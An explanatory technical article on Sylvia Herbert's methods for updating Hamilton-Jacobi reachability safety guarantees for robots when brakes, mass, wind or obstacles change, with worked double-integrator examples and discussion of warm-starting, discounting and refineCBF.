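# Sylvia Herbert's methods for updating reachability safety guarantees online

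## What does a reachability guarantee promise, and why does it lapse when conditions change?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method in control theory for calculating the states from which a moving machine can avoid failure forever. A state is the list of numbers used to predict the machine's motion; for a simple car, it might be position, heading and speed. An engineer supplies a model of how the machine moves, a limit on disturbances such as wind or errors in the model, and a definition of failure, which is usually a collision. The calculation produces both the safe states and a control rule for avoiding failure from them. Distance to the nearest obstacle is not enough to establish safety, as Derajić (2026) stresses in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. A robot can be far from a wall and still be bound to hit it because it is moving too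 fast or pointing the wrong way.

A reachability guarantee is a theorem about a model of the robot and its surroundings. If the robot picks up a parcel, the wind rises above the limit assumed in the model, or somebody parks a trolley in the corridor, the model no longer matches the real conditions. The theorem is still true of the model, but it no longer guarantees that the real robot is safe.

This problem is a main line of Sylvia Herbert's research. She took her doctorate at UC Berkeley with Claire Tomlin and runs the Safe Autonomous Systems Lab at UC San Diego, according to the university's *Faculty Profiles*. In *Safe Real-World Autonomy in Uncertain and Unstructured Environments*, a talk on her work, Herbert said that safety analyses depend on assumptions "that will often be wrong in practice". Her lab writes in *Safe Learning via Warm-starting* that when we learn something new about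 the world, "we need to update our safety analysis to maintain guarantees", but for realistic systems a fresh calculation can be infeasible. Warm-starting means beginning a new calculation from an old answer.

### The worst disturbance as an opponent

The guarantee has to hold for every disturbance within the limit, so researchers usually treat the problem as a game between two players. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial that Herbert co-wrote, gives an example with two aircraft. One player flies the first aircraft and tries to stay at least five miles from the second horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The other player flies the second aircraft and tries to get closer than that. The calculation identifies every combination of positions and headings that the first pilot must avoid because the second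 could win from there, however well the first one flies.

Bansal and colleagues justify modeling wind as an adversary, though it has no intentions, because whatever the controller does, some disturbance within the limit will be the worst one for it, and a guarantee must cover that one too. The disturbance can depend on the control up to the present instant, but not on future control. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which makes the resulting notion of safety a conservative, worst-case one, as Paudel and Borquez (2026) note in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*.

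The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure. A function l(x) measures how far the state x is from that set, and is positive outside it and zero or negative inside. Only the smallest l along a path counts, so a robot that clips an obstacle and drives on has failed. The *value function* V(x) is the smallest l the robot will ever reach starting from x, when the control is chosen to make this number as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible.

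The robot can stay safe forever from any state x where V(x) is positive, and these states make up the *safe set*. The other states, where V(x) is zero or negative, make up the *backward reachable tube*. (A tube covers failure at any time, while a backward reachable set, in the strict usage, covers failure only at one fixed time.) The disturbance can force a failure from every state in the tube, so no method can certify a larger safe set under the same assumptions.

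### Working backwards

For nonlinear systems engineers can rarely write V down as a formula. They lay a grid over the states instead and fill in the numbers by repeated updating. At the start each grid point carries its own distance l(x). Each round then looks one short time step ahead:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min { l(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(x′) }

Here x′ is the state the robot reaches from x one step later, under control u and disturbance d. The inner part picks the control whose worst outcome is least bad. Because of the outer minimum, a state inside the unsafe set never gets a better value than its own l, so a later escape cannot erase the failure. After k rounds, the grid holds the worst margin over the next k steps. When further rounds no longer change the values, the calculation has converged and the values cover all future time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang,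 Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition for why this happens in many systems. Once the controller has had enough time to steer away from danger, more time rarely changes the outcome.

The value function also determines the controller. Its gradient at a state points in the direction that increases the safety margin fastest, so the safest control is the one that moves the state furthest along the gradient under the worst-case disturbance. This is the control u that maximizes the minimum over disturbances d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d), where f is the model's rate of change of the state. The robot need not always use this control. Wang and colleagues describe a *safety filter*, which passes an ordinary controller's commands through and substitutes the safest control only when V has fallen to zero. The filter interferes as little as the guarantee allows, but the abrupt switch can make a robot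 jitter along the boundary of the safe set.

A robot that starts in the safe set, and switches to the safest control by the time it reaches the boundary, will never enter the unsafe set under any disturbance within the limit. This guarantee assumes that the model, the limits and the unsafe set are correct. It also assumes that the robot knows its exact state, but Paudel and Borquez point out that real robots with noisy sensors do not.

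### A robot that has to brake

An example with two state variables can illustrate all of this. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Herbert's updating method, uses a *double integrator*. This is a point on a line with position p and velocity v, whose control is an acceleration of at most b in either direction. The unsafe set is the strip |p| ≤ 2, at any velocity. For now there is no disturbance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) applies the same equations to a car driving straight at a wall.

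Let the robot approach the strip from the right, so that v is negative. The best it can do is to brake fully. It then needs |v|/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of |v|/2, and covers a distance of v²/(2b). It is safe only if it stops before reaching the strip:

p > 2 + v²/(2b)

At v = −2 with b = 1, the stopping distance is 2 and the robot is safe beyond p = 4. A robot at p = 5 will stop at p = 3 with a margin of 1, so the value function at that state is 1. If b drops to 0.5, the stopping distance doubles to 4 and the safe region begins at p = 6. The value at p = 5 falls from 1 to −1, even though the robot has not moved and no obstacle has come nearer. Braking as hard as it can, the robot enters the strip two seconds later at a speed of 1 and stops inside it at p = 1.

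The backward update arrives at the same numbers in stages. This is the value at p = 5 and v = −2 as the calculation looks further ahead:

| Seconds looked ahead | Value with b = 1 | Value with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |

The number stops changing when the computation looks two seconds ahead for the robot with good brakes, and four seconds ahead for the one with weak brakes. Both robots still look safe if the computation covers only one second, so a guarantee for all time needs the converged function.

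V also gives the expected controller. In the safe region to the right of the strip, with v negative, V equals p − 2 − v²/(2b). Its partial derivatives with respect to p and v are 1 and −v/b, both positive, so the control that maximizes V's rate of change is full acceleration to the right, which here means full braking. V stays constant under full braking and falls under anything gentler.

The same shape also appears in more detailed models. Wang and colleagues compute the safe set for a car on a race track, modeled with five variables. At higher speeds, the set shrinks away from the track's edges because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

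A robot that is still safe after its brakes weaken can end up in the strip if its safety filter keeps using the old value function. Suppose the robot is at p = 7 with v = −2 and b = 0.5. It is inside the true safe set, which begins at p = 6. But a filter using the value function for b = 1 doesn't intervene until p = 4, when the robot needs four units to stop and has only two. It reaches the strip at a speed of about 1.4. Most of the danger in an outdated guarantee comes from cases like this, where the robot had time to brake but the filter intervened too late.

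### Changes for the worse and for the better

Weak brakes are one of several changes that can make a guarantee lapse. Herbert and colleagues consider changes in the unsafe set, the control authority (how strongly the robot can act on its own motion) and the disturbance bound. Bajcsy gives a similar list in *Updating Safety Online*, a lecture in a course on robot safety, and adds uncertainty about the environment and about learned components.

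A change in mass counts as a change in control authority. In the quadcopter model that Herbert and colleagues use, the upward acceleration is the thrust command times a constant divided by the mass, minus gravity. They let the mass rise by five per cent, from 5 to 5.25, as it might when the vehicle collects rain or a package. With their constants, the greatest upward acceleration then falls by about a tenth, from 0.82 to about 0.73 times gravity.

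The disturbance bound affects the double integrator in much the same way. In the 2019 paper, the disturbance adds directly to the velocity. If it can push the robot towards the strip at a speed of up to 1, then a robot with v = −2 and b = 1 closes at 3 and must accelerate until its own velocity is +1 just to stop getting closer. The stopping distance becomes 3²/2 = 4.5, and the edge of the safe region moves from p = 4 to p = 6.5. Even a robot with v = 0 now has to stay at least half a unit away from the strip.

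How a guarantee should be updated depends on the direction of the change. An *adverse change*, such as a larger unsafe set, weaker control or a higher disturbance bound, can only shrink the true safe set. A *favourable change*, such as an obstacle that disappears, a parcel delivered or a lower bound on the wind, can only enlarge it. Herbert and colleagues give a short proof, which uses the fact that V is a maximum over controls of a minimum over disturbances. Weaker control leaves fewer controls to maximise over, and a higher disturbance bound adds disturbances to minimise over, so neither can raise V at any state. A larger unsafe set cannot raise l, the distance to that set, at any state, so it cannot raise V either. By the same reasoning, the opposite changes cannot lower V.

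After an adverse change, the old value function is *optimistic*. It may classify an unsafe state as safe, as it did at p = 5, so the guarantee has lapsed. After a favourable change, the old function is *conservative*, meaning that it classifies some safe states as unsafe. It remains *sound* because it never classifies an unsafe state as safe. If the brakes improve from b = 1 to b = 2, the robot at v = −2 could go as near as p = 3 before braking, but a filter using the old function intervenes at p = 4. This causes no collision, but it wastes room and may keep the robot from getting through a narrow corridor.

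Many real changes make it easier to stay safe in some ways and harder in others. When an obstacle moves sideways, some states become safe and others become unsafe, and a drone may drop its load just as the wind picks up. The old function can then overstate safety in one region and understate it in another.

### The price of starting again

One remedy is to rerun the whole calculation with the new assumptions. This takes little computation for the double integrator, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion. At eight bytes per point, storing a single value function for six variables takes eight terabytes. Every round of updating has to visit every point, and a finer grid requires shorter time steps and therefore more rounds. *Refining Almost-Safe Value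 Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Herbert's lab, puts the usual limit at fewer than six state variables, and Derajić puts it at roughly five or six.

Some models can be split into smaller ones to get around this limit. For example, the quadcopter model used by Herbert and colleagues has ten state variables, but it separates into two parts with four variables each and one with two. Neural networks can also replace the grid, but the result is no longer certain. Derajić observes that a small error near the boundary can make the network label an unsafe state as safe.

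Even when the grid fits in memory, the computation is slow relative to the robot's motion. Bajcsy reports 51.7 seconds for one full computation with a four-variable vehicle model, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels more than fifty metres. The computation for the split quadcopter after its mass and the wind increased took Herbert and colleagues about 3.7 hours. Their full computations for the double integrator took between 6 and 21 seconds on a desktop computer, but the robot at p = 5 with failing brakes has only two seconds.

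## When can the old answer be reused without losing the guarantee?

The standard guarantee depends on starting the calculation from l, the distance to the unsafe set. Herbert and colleagues wanted to start from the old value function instead. After a small change in mass or wind, it is usually closer to the new answer than l is, so fewer rounds of updating might be enough. Their 2019 paper proves how much of the guarantee still holds.

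Let k(x) be the starting function, and let n count the rounds of updating from here on. Looking T seconds ahead, the standard value of a state is

Vₗ(x, T) = max over u of min over d of min { lowest l on the path, l at the end of the path }

and the warm-started value is

Vₖ(x, T) = max over u of min over d of min { lowest l on the path, k at the end of the path }

The second l in the first line is redundant, but it makes the two lines easier to compare. In the second line, k stands in for everything that happens after time T. If k is already the true value function V, the result is correct for every T. Both lines use the same update rule on the grid and differ only in the grid's initial values.

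### The converged result is never optimistic

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any starting function. If the warm-started calculation converges, its result is nowhere higher than the true value function.

The proof relies on the fact that if one function is nowhere higher than another, this is still true after a round of updating both, because taking maximums and minimums preserves order. After one round, the warm-started function is nowhere higher than l, because the outer minimum in the update caps every value at l(x). The standard calculation starts from l, so after n more rounds of both, the warm-started function at round n + 1 is nowhere higher than the standard one at round n. The same order holds between their limits.

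A state with a positive warm-started value also has a positive true value, so it is safe. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, state the equivalent result that the converged safe set always lies inside the true one. Values from an unfinished calculation guarantee safety only over the time horizon computed so far.

### When the result is exact

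A sound answer can still be useless, for example if it classifies every state as unsafe. Theorem 2 shows that the computation recovers the true value function exactly if the starting function is at or above it at every state.

The update leaves the true function V unchanged because V has converged. If k is nowhere below V, the order property keeps the warm-started values from falling below V. Theorem 1 shows that their limit cannot lie above V, so the limit must be V. The warm-started values are guaranteed to converge because they stay between V and the values from the standard calculation, which converge to V, and are at most one round behind that calculation.

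The robot with failing brakes illustrates both theorems. It is at p = 5 with v = −2, and b has just dropped from 1 to 0.5, so its value should fall from 1 to −1:

| Seconds looked ahead | Standard start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.875 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The warm-started value is never above the standard value and never below −1. The warm-started calculation classifies the state as unsafe with a lookahead of about 1.2 seconds, compared with two seconds for the standard calculation. Both take four seconds of lookahead to reach −1, because the robot takes four seconds to stop whichever starting value is used.

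All the adverse changes meet this condition, since they can only lower the true value function. Herbert and colleagues state the result for a larger unsafe set as Proposition 1, where the new distance l′ satisfies l′ ≤ l. The paper prints this inequality backwards, but the proof uses it correctly. Proposition 2 covers weaker control, and the result for a stronger disturbance follows by similar reasoning. After any of these changes, starting from the old answer gives exactly the same result as a full recalculation.

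The paper also states that a converged result is never more conservative than its starting function. This is true after a favourable change but not in general. In the table, for example, the value falls from 1 to −1, as it must.

### Favourable changes and stuck values

After a favourable change, the old value function lies at or below the new one, so the warm-started values have to rise to reach it. They never fall below their starting values or exceed the new value function, but they may stop rising before they reach it.

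Warm-started values usually reach the correct new values. Suppose the brakes recover from b = 0.5 to b = 1. At p = 5 and v = −2, the old value is −1 and the new one is 1. The warm start gives 0.5 with a one-second horizon and 1 with a two-second horizon. After two seconds the robot has braked to a stop at p = 3, where the old function already gives the correct value for a robot at rest. In general, the warm start reaches the new value when the robot can follow its best path to a state whose old value is already high enough.

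A flat function has no such state. If k equals the same low number everywhere, the best and worst next states both have that value, and the update returns it unchanged. The calculation is then stuck at a wrong solution. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that the undiscounted equation for a converged value function can have several solutions.

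Herbert and colleagues give two examples with the double integrator. In the first, they started below the true value function, with slopes that were wrong everywhere. The update flattened the slopes, the values stopped moving, and every state ended up in the backward reachable tube. In the second, they started from zero everywhere. The values fell to nearly the right level where the true value was negative and stayed at zero where it was positive. They describe the resulting tube as slightly too large, which must mean that they drew its boundary where the values turn clearly negative. Their definition of the tube counts zero as unsafe, so under that definition this result has no safe states.

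They found such failures "hard to come by". Almost every start they tried converged exactly, including one built from randomly placed circles, and they call the start with wrong slopes fairly unrealistic. But a flat start can arise from a real calculation. For example, suppose a boat with a top speed of 1 is in a current of up to 2, near the same strip |p| ≤ 2. The current can drag the boat from anywhere to the middle of the strip, so the converged value is −2 at every state. If the current then drops to 0.5, the boat can stay out of the strip, but a warm start from the old function stays at −2, so the engineer has to start again from l.

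### Values that never settle

Theorem 1 compares limits, but Herbert and colleagues don't prove that the limit of the warm-started calculation exists. Tonkens and colleagues explicitly assume convergence in their later version of the theorem, and they give no convergence rate.

The limit can fail to exist. Take a turntable whose only state is its angle θ. At first it can stop wherever it likes, and its safety margin is l = ½ sin θ, so half the circle is unsafe. Since it can stay put, its value function is also ½ sin θ. Then the obstacle disappears, so that l = 1 at every angle, and at the same moment the brake fails and the table turns at one radian per second. Every state is now safe, with a true value of 1. But the warm-started value after looking T seconds ahead is ½ sin(θ + T), a wave that travels round the circle and repeats every 6.3 seconds. Each angle alternates between safe and unsafe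 for as long as the calculation runs. None of these values is optimistic, but they don't converge to anything. (On a real grid, interpolation would gradually smooth the wave into a constant, which would still be too low.)

This failure required simultaneous favourable and adverse changes. A purely adverse change cannot cause it, because the values converge to the true function from above. A purely favourable change cannot cause it either if the old function had converged, because the values can then only rise, and never above the true function. These guarantees do not cover mixed changes or rough initial guesses.

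### Discounting, the earlier remedy

An older method converges from any start. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, gave failures less weight the later they happen. They cap l at some number L and use the update

Uₙ₊₁(x) = min { l(x) − L, γ · max over u of min over d of Uₙ(x′) }

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The discounted value is U + L. Subtracting L first makes every margin zero or negative, so that multiplying by γ moves later margins towards zero, where they matter less.

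This update is a *contraction*. Each round multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ, so every starting function leads to the same answer. The undiscounted update is not a contraction, because it leaves two different low constants unchanged. When Akametalu and colleagues started both methods from zero on a double integrator, the discounted one came within 0.0003 of its usual answer and the undiscounted one failed. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns values from trial and error, also use discounting for safety problems because it gives scalable convergence from any start.

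Convergence can be slow, however. With γ = 0.999, the contraction property only ensures that the error halves every 693 rounds. A smaller γ reduces the effect of the initial values faster, but it distorts the answer more and can make unsafe states look safe. For example, if the robot is at p = 5 with weak brakes, l is capped at 10, and the discount rate is 0.1 per second, the discounted value is about 1.8, although the robot is certain to enter the strip. To get a sound answer, Akametalu and colleagues raise the threshold for safety from zero to a number that depends on how long the worst moment can take to arrive. If it takes at most four seconds, the threshold here is about 3.3, and the state correctly counts as unsafe.

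Another version of discounting multiplies l itself by a shrinking factor. This keeps the safe set correct, but Choi and colleagues note that the value becomes zero throughout the set, leaving no gradient to guide the controller. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents a newer discounted update that is a contraction and preserves the boundary of the reachable set.

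### How much time it saved

Herbert and colleagues compared standard, warm-started and discounted calculations on the double integrator and the quadcopter. They stopped a double-integrator run when no value changed by more than 0.001 in a step. For the discounted runs they used γ = 0.999 and raised it to 1 after convergence. Numbers of steps are in brackets:

| Change | Standard | Warm start | Discounted |
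|---|---|---|---|
| Larger unsafe set | 6.4 s (115) | 6.0 s (109) | 12.5 s (231) |
| Weaker control | 6.5 s (124) | 6.0 s (111) | 20.3 s (374) |
| Stronger disturbance | 21.4 s (311) | 7.7 s (112) | 13.3 s (195) |
| Quadcopter, adverse | 3.7 h (86) | 2.8 h (65) | over 18 h (over 401) |
| Smaller unsafe set | 6.0 s (110) | 9.3 s (169) | 21.2 s (385) |
| Stronger control | 6.8 s (124) | 6.1 s (111) | 20.5 s (374) |
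| Weaker disturbance | 6.0 s (110) | 11.7 s (213) | 19.0 s (346) |
| Quadcopter, favourable | 0.68 h (50) | 0.67 h (48) | 1.12 h (82) |

The abstract reports a speed-up of 1.6 times over the standard method, which appears to be the average for the four adverse changes (1.56). The average over all eight rows is 1.19. The stronger disturbance accounts for most of the 1.56 speed-up, and the other three adverse changes average only 1.16. The paper doesn't explain this outlier. In a hand calculation with a disturbance of up to 1, both starts require a three-second lookahead at p = 5 and v = −2, so the saving may come more from the grid or the stopping rule than from the robot.

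Two of the favourable changes made warm-starting slower than starting again. For example, when the strip shrinks from |p| ≤ 2 to |p| ≤ 1, the true value for a robot at rest at p = 3 rises from 1 to 2. The standard calculation starts at 2 because l is 2, while the warm start begins with the old value of 1. It reaches 2 only when its time horizon is long enough for the robot to drive to p = 4, which takes 1.4 seconds. Stronger brakes don't cause this delay because the old function already gave the correct value for robots at rest.

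In this case, the engineer can get round the problem by adding 1 to the old function everywhere. The strip shrank by one unit on each side, so no value can have risen by more than 1. The starting function is therefore never below the new answer, and Theorem 2 applies. However, the values may be optimistic until the calculation converges.

The comparison with discounting is less informative. According to the abstract, warm-starting is 6.2 times faster, but the only matching ratio in the table is the quadcopter's step count, 401 to 65, and the discounted run had not finished. Herbert and colleagues say they did not tune the discount factor, and they list the need for tuning as a drawback of the method. A tuned factor might have narrowed the gap. Convergence is also hard to detect when values change slowly. A tight stopping rule may never trigger, and they warn that a loose one may trigger at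 the wrong answer. In earlier experiments by Akametalu and colleagues, warm-starting a discounted calculation for a pursuit game cut the time from 417 to 309 seconds when the evader became more agile, but only from 301 to 297 when the pursuer did.

For the quadcopter, the adverse change was the five per cent increase in mass together with a rise in the horizontal disturbance bound from 1 to 1.5. "Exact" here means exact up to numerical error, and the warm-started result differed from the true solution by up to 0.189 in the horizontal parts of the model and 0.003 in the vertical part. After an adverse change, the values decrease toward the solution, so stopping early leaves them too high and therefore optimistic. The standard calculation has the same weakness because it starts from l and also decreases.

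The favourable change was smaller, with the mass falling from 5 to 4.8 and the horizontal disturbance bound from 1 to 0.95. Warm-starting saved two of fifty steps. Even the better result, 2.8 hours instead of 3.7, is far too slow for a quadcopter already flying with a newly collected parcel.

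## Can a half-finished update be trusted while the robot is moving?

A moving robot has to act on whatever values the computer has produced so far. After T seconds of lookahead in a warm-started calculation, a positive value means the robot can avoid failure for T seconds, whatever the disturbance does, and end in a state that the starting function k classifies as safe. If k is right about that final state, the robot can stay safe forever; otherwise, the guarantee covers only the T seconds. T measures predicted motion, which may take the computer far more or far less than T seconds to calculate.

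### What the direction of the change decides

Suppose the update starts from the value function that had converged before the change. If the change favours the robot, the values only rise and never exceed the new value function, so every intermediate result is sound. The values cannot fall because another update under the old conditions would have left them unchanged, and the new conditions can only help the robot.

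For example, when the brakes recover from b = 0.5 to b = 1, the value at p = 5 and v = −2 starts at −1 and turns positive at 0.59 seconds of lookahead. In that time, full braking brings the robot to p = 4 at a speed of 1.41, and from there even the weak brakes could stop it. Herbert and colleagues point out that a fresh calculation lacks this property even after a favourable change, because it starts from l and works downwards.

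After an adverse change the values sink towards the new value function instead, and until convergence some unsafe states may still have positive values.

The robot whose brakes drop from b = 1 to b = 0.5 shows how much this matters. At p = 5 and v = −2, the warm-started value after T seconds of lookahead is

1 − T + T²/8

for T up to 4. It reaches zero at about T = 1.17. Up to that point the calculation classifies the state as safe, although a robot braking fully from there enters the strip after two seconds. With one second of lookahead, for instance, the robot can indeed brake without failing, and it ends at p = 3.25 with v = −1.5. The old function counts that state as safe because good brakes would need only 1.125 units to stop. The weak brakes need 2.25, and only 1.25 are left.

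For robots moving at v = −2, the edge of the region classified as safe starts at p = 4. It moves to about 4.9 after one second of lookahead, 5.5 after two and 5.9 after three, and reaches the correct value of 6 after four. A robot at p = 7 that keeps its speed crosses the true edge half a second after the brakes weaken, so the update has half a second to finish. In the 2019 experiments, computing each 0.01-second step of lookahead took about 0.054 seconds. At that rate, even 1.17 seconds of lookahead would take more than six seconds to compute.

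A mixed change gives neither property, because a value that is still too high in one place can pull up values elsewhere.

### A claim that every step is safer

In 2022 Tonkens and Herbert proposed using unfinished results on purpose. Their algorithm, refineCBF, starts from a *control barrier function*. This is a function h whose positive region is meant to be a safe set, and a safety filter uses it to limit how fast the robot may approach the boundary. The filter chooses the control closest to the ordinary controller's command that satisfies

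dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the region h may fall quickly, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. This is gentler than a filter that does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely.

Engineers often write such functions by hand or train a neural network to produce them, and either way the positive region may not be safe. RefineCBF starts with one of these functions and improves it with the usual updates. According to the abstract, each result is "provably at least as safe as the prior iteration". Tonkens and Herbert conclude that a robot can use the function while the computer is still refining it.

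Tonkens and Herbert's main example is a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver wants to travel at 24 metres per second behind a slower car, and the gap must be at least a fixed look-ahead time multiplied by the car's speed. If one ignores friction, a short formula gives the safe set, with a braking term like the one for the double integrator. The formula is also safe for the real car, because friction helps it slow down, but it is conservative, especially at high speed. Refining it enlarged the safe set and let the car hold its desired speed for longer. When they stopped the calculation partway, the half-refined function still kept the car safe, but a half-finished calculation started from l did not.

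The example fits the favourable case, since its starting function was already sound. According to the theorem, an update to any candidate function, even an unsound one, never raises a state's value above the larger of its true and previous values. If this holds, no unsafe state's value could ever go from negative to positive.

A small counterexample shows that this is false. It is not from the literature, but it can be checked by hand. A parcel lies on a conveyor belt that moves at one metre per second towards a drop at x = 10. The parcel cannot stop, so ẋ = 1. The margin l is 10 − x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Every parcel eventually goes over the edge, so the true value is −1 everywhere. Let the starting function be k = 2x − 1, limited to the same range.

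At x = 0 the starting value is −1, which is correct. After one second the parcel is at x = 1. It has not fallen, and both l and k equal 1 there. The updated value at x = 0 is therefore +1, although the theorem's upper bound is −1. It stays positive until the lookahead reaches ten seconds. The final value at each position is still correct, as the 2019 theorem on exact results guarantees when k is nowhere below the true value. The error is in the claim about the intermediate values.

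The proof is wrong because it treats each state separately. According to the proof, once a state's value reaches the true value, it must stay there. But the next value at a state depends on the values at the states the robot moves to, and those may still be wrong. In the belt example, the value at x = 0 becomes too optimistic because it is computed from the value at x = 1, which is already too optimistic.

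A later remark in the same paper narrows the guarantee to the lookahead computed so far, except that a candidate that was safe at the start remains safe throughout. This agrees with the argument for favourable changes. According to the remark, a filter can often ignore changes in h during the calculation.

That shortcut is risky after an adverse change. With the old function for b = 1, a robot at p = 4 and v = −2 has h = 0, so the filter requires that h not fall. But with b = 0.5, h falls by one unit per second even under full braking, so no available control satisfies the filter. To get even the finite guarantee of T seconds of safety, the robot must first follow the function for a T-second horizon and then those for shorter and shorter horizons, instead of treating the latest function as final.

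### Shrinking first, then growing

In their 2026 paper, Tonkens and colleagues extend the theory to bounded disturbances and drop the general claim. They say that plain refineCBF, started from an arbitrary candidate, can expand its safe set to include unsafe states. To fix this, they use two update rules in turn. Let H be the fastest rate at which the robot can raise h against the worst disturbance, and let Δ be the time step. H is negative where h must fall whatever the robot does.

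The first rule can only shrink the safe set:

new h = h + Δ · min { 0, H }

The second can also enlarge it:

new h = min { l, h + Δ · H }

The second rule is the ordinary warm-start update in another form. The first accepts every fall and refuses every rise. Applied to the conveyor belt, with k first cut down to l wherever it was higher, the two rules classify these positions as safe:

| Seconds looked ahead | Rule that can enlarge | Rule that only shrinks |
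|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 10 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 9 | 0.5 to 9 |
| 5 | −4.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 9.5 | −9 to 0.5 | none |

The falsely safe stretch stays 9.5 metres long and slides back along the belt under the enlarging rule, but it gets shorter until it disappears under the shrinking rule.

A variant called SafeAdapt-refineCBF applies the shrinking rule until the values stop changing. This leaves a region, possibly empty, in which the robot can stay forever without failing. The algorithm then switches to the enlarging rule. Tonkens and colleagues prove that from any state this rule adds, the robot can avoid failure until it reaches the earlier region, where it can then remain. The proof holds even if the starting function is inaccurate, as long as the robot never has to leave the region where that function is positive.

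Under the restated theorem, the set of falsely safe states never grows from one iteration to the next. This avoids the conveyor counterexample and gives a way to handle mixed changes. If any part of a change is adverse, the algorithm returns to its shrinking phase and later recovers the safe states it gave up. It is more conservative in the meantime. Tonkens and colleagues intend the method for surroundings that change and then stay fixed for a while, because every further adverse change restarts the shrinking phase.

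The "Safer with every iteration" theorem describes the map of safe states, not the robot's situation. The researchers acknowledge in a remark that when an adverse change arrives, the robot may already be in a state that has just become unsafe. They suggest steering it towards the nearest state in the current safe set, or making the filter stricter to allow for the falling values, although the robot may then have no control strong enough to satisfy the filter.

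The two-phase method also doesn't make an adverse update any faster. When the update starts from a converged old value function and the change is purely adverse, no value would rise under either rule, so both rules give the same numbers. With failing brakes, the state at p = 5 still counts as safe until the lookahead reaches 1.17 seconds, so the robot needs some other protection until the update is complete.

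### Retreating to a stricter level

A robot can sometimes gain time by moving deeper into its old safe set, keeping V above some positive level α instead of zero. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) proves when this works.

Because V has converged, every state in the safe set has a control that keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the old bound. So a robot that starts where V ≥ α can stay there, for any α ≥ 0. Its path is continuous, so it can leave that region only by crossing the surface where V = α. If the old bound still holds everywhere on that surface, the old safety controller can keep the robot inside, even if the disturbance exceeds the bound elsewhere.

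This suits a disturbance that affects only part of the space, such as a fan that blows hardest near the floor. It doesn't help the robot with weak brakes. Because the brakes are weak everywhere, a robot moving towards the strip loses value at every level α, even under full braking. The proof also gives no way to find a suitable level, and there may not be one between zero and the robot's present value.

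The 2017 framework therefore estimates the chance that a suitable level exists. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the disturbance at each state and the uncertainty of that prediction, and updates it with measurements taken in flight. The safety controller takes over when the chance drops below a chosen threshold. Checking whole surfaces takes a lot of computation, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once. A version that needs less computation checks only whether the old bound is still likely to hold at the robot's current state, but it gives up the guarantee for the whole flight.

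The researchers tested the version that needs less computation on a small quadcopter following a slow up-and-down path. They assumed unmodelled accelerations of at most 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, aimed at the quadcopter and angled slightly upwards. Without the check, the quadcopter struck the ground repeatedly. With it, the safety controller intervened as soon as measurements near the floor no longer matched the model, and the quadcopter stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. They did not recompute the value function in this test, so the retreat alone kept the quadcopter off the ground.

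Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, combined the retreat with warm-starting in wind simulations. The quadcopter stayed within a stricter level of the old function until the new one was ready. They consider the retreat generally too conservative, but it gives the quadcopter a temporary safe region during the computation.

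### Arranging for all news to be good

Another approach is to start with assumptions so cautious that later information can only relax them. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) does this for robots without a map. The method, developed without Herbert, treats all space the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle, so at the start only a small area around the robot counts as clear. The unsafe set shrinks when the sensor reveals free space and does not grow when it reveals a real obstacle, because that space already counted as blocked.

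If nothing in the world moves, each new observation either leaves the safe set unchanged or enlarges it. The robot can therefore keep using the last converged safe set, which remains sound however long the next calculation takes. A slow update delays the robot, because the safety controller keeps it out of space that is free, but it does not cause a collision.

Bajcsy and colleagues start the new calculation from l in newly seen free space and from the old value function elsewhere. They don't use the old values in the new space because those are negative and might rise slowly or get stuck. But starting from l is optimistic, so the unfinished results are not sound, unlike those from a pure warm start after a favourable change. The robot stays safe because it keeps using the old set until the new calculation has converged, and Bajcsy and colleagues prove that the converged result is never optimistic.

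They also cut the work by updating only part of the grid. The calculation begins with the newly seen states and their neighbours. States whose values stop changing drop off the list, and the neighbours of those that do change join it. In simulations of a car with three state variables, a camera and a planner that searches for paths by random branching, the average times were:

| Method | Time per update |
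|---|---|
| Full calculation | 45.7 s |
| Warm start | 26.3 s |
| Warm start with local updates | 0.6 s |

With a laser scanner that sees in all directions, the times were 21.1, 6.1 and 1.1 seconds. The cautious start caused few errors in the end. With the camera and the same planner, local updates wrongly classified about 0.5 per cent of the states as unsafe. The camera's narrow view restricted the robot more, because it left more space unseen and made the safety controller intervene more often. In one simulated building, the controller turned the robot on the spot at a doorway so that it could see more before going through.

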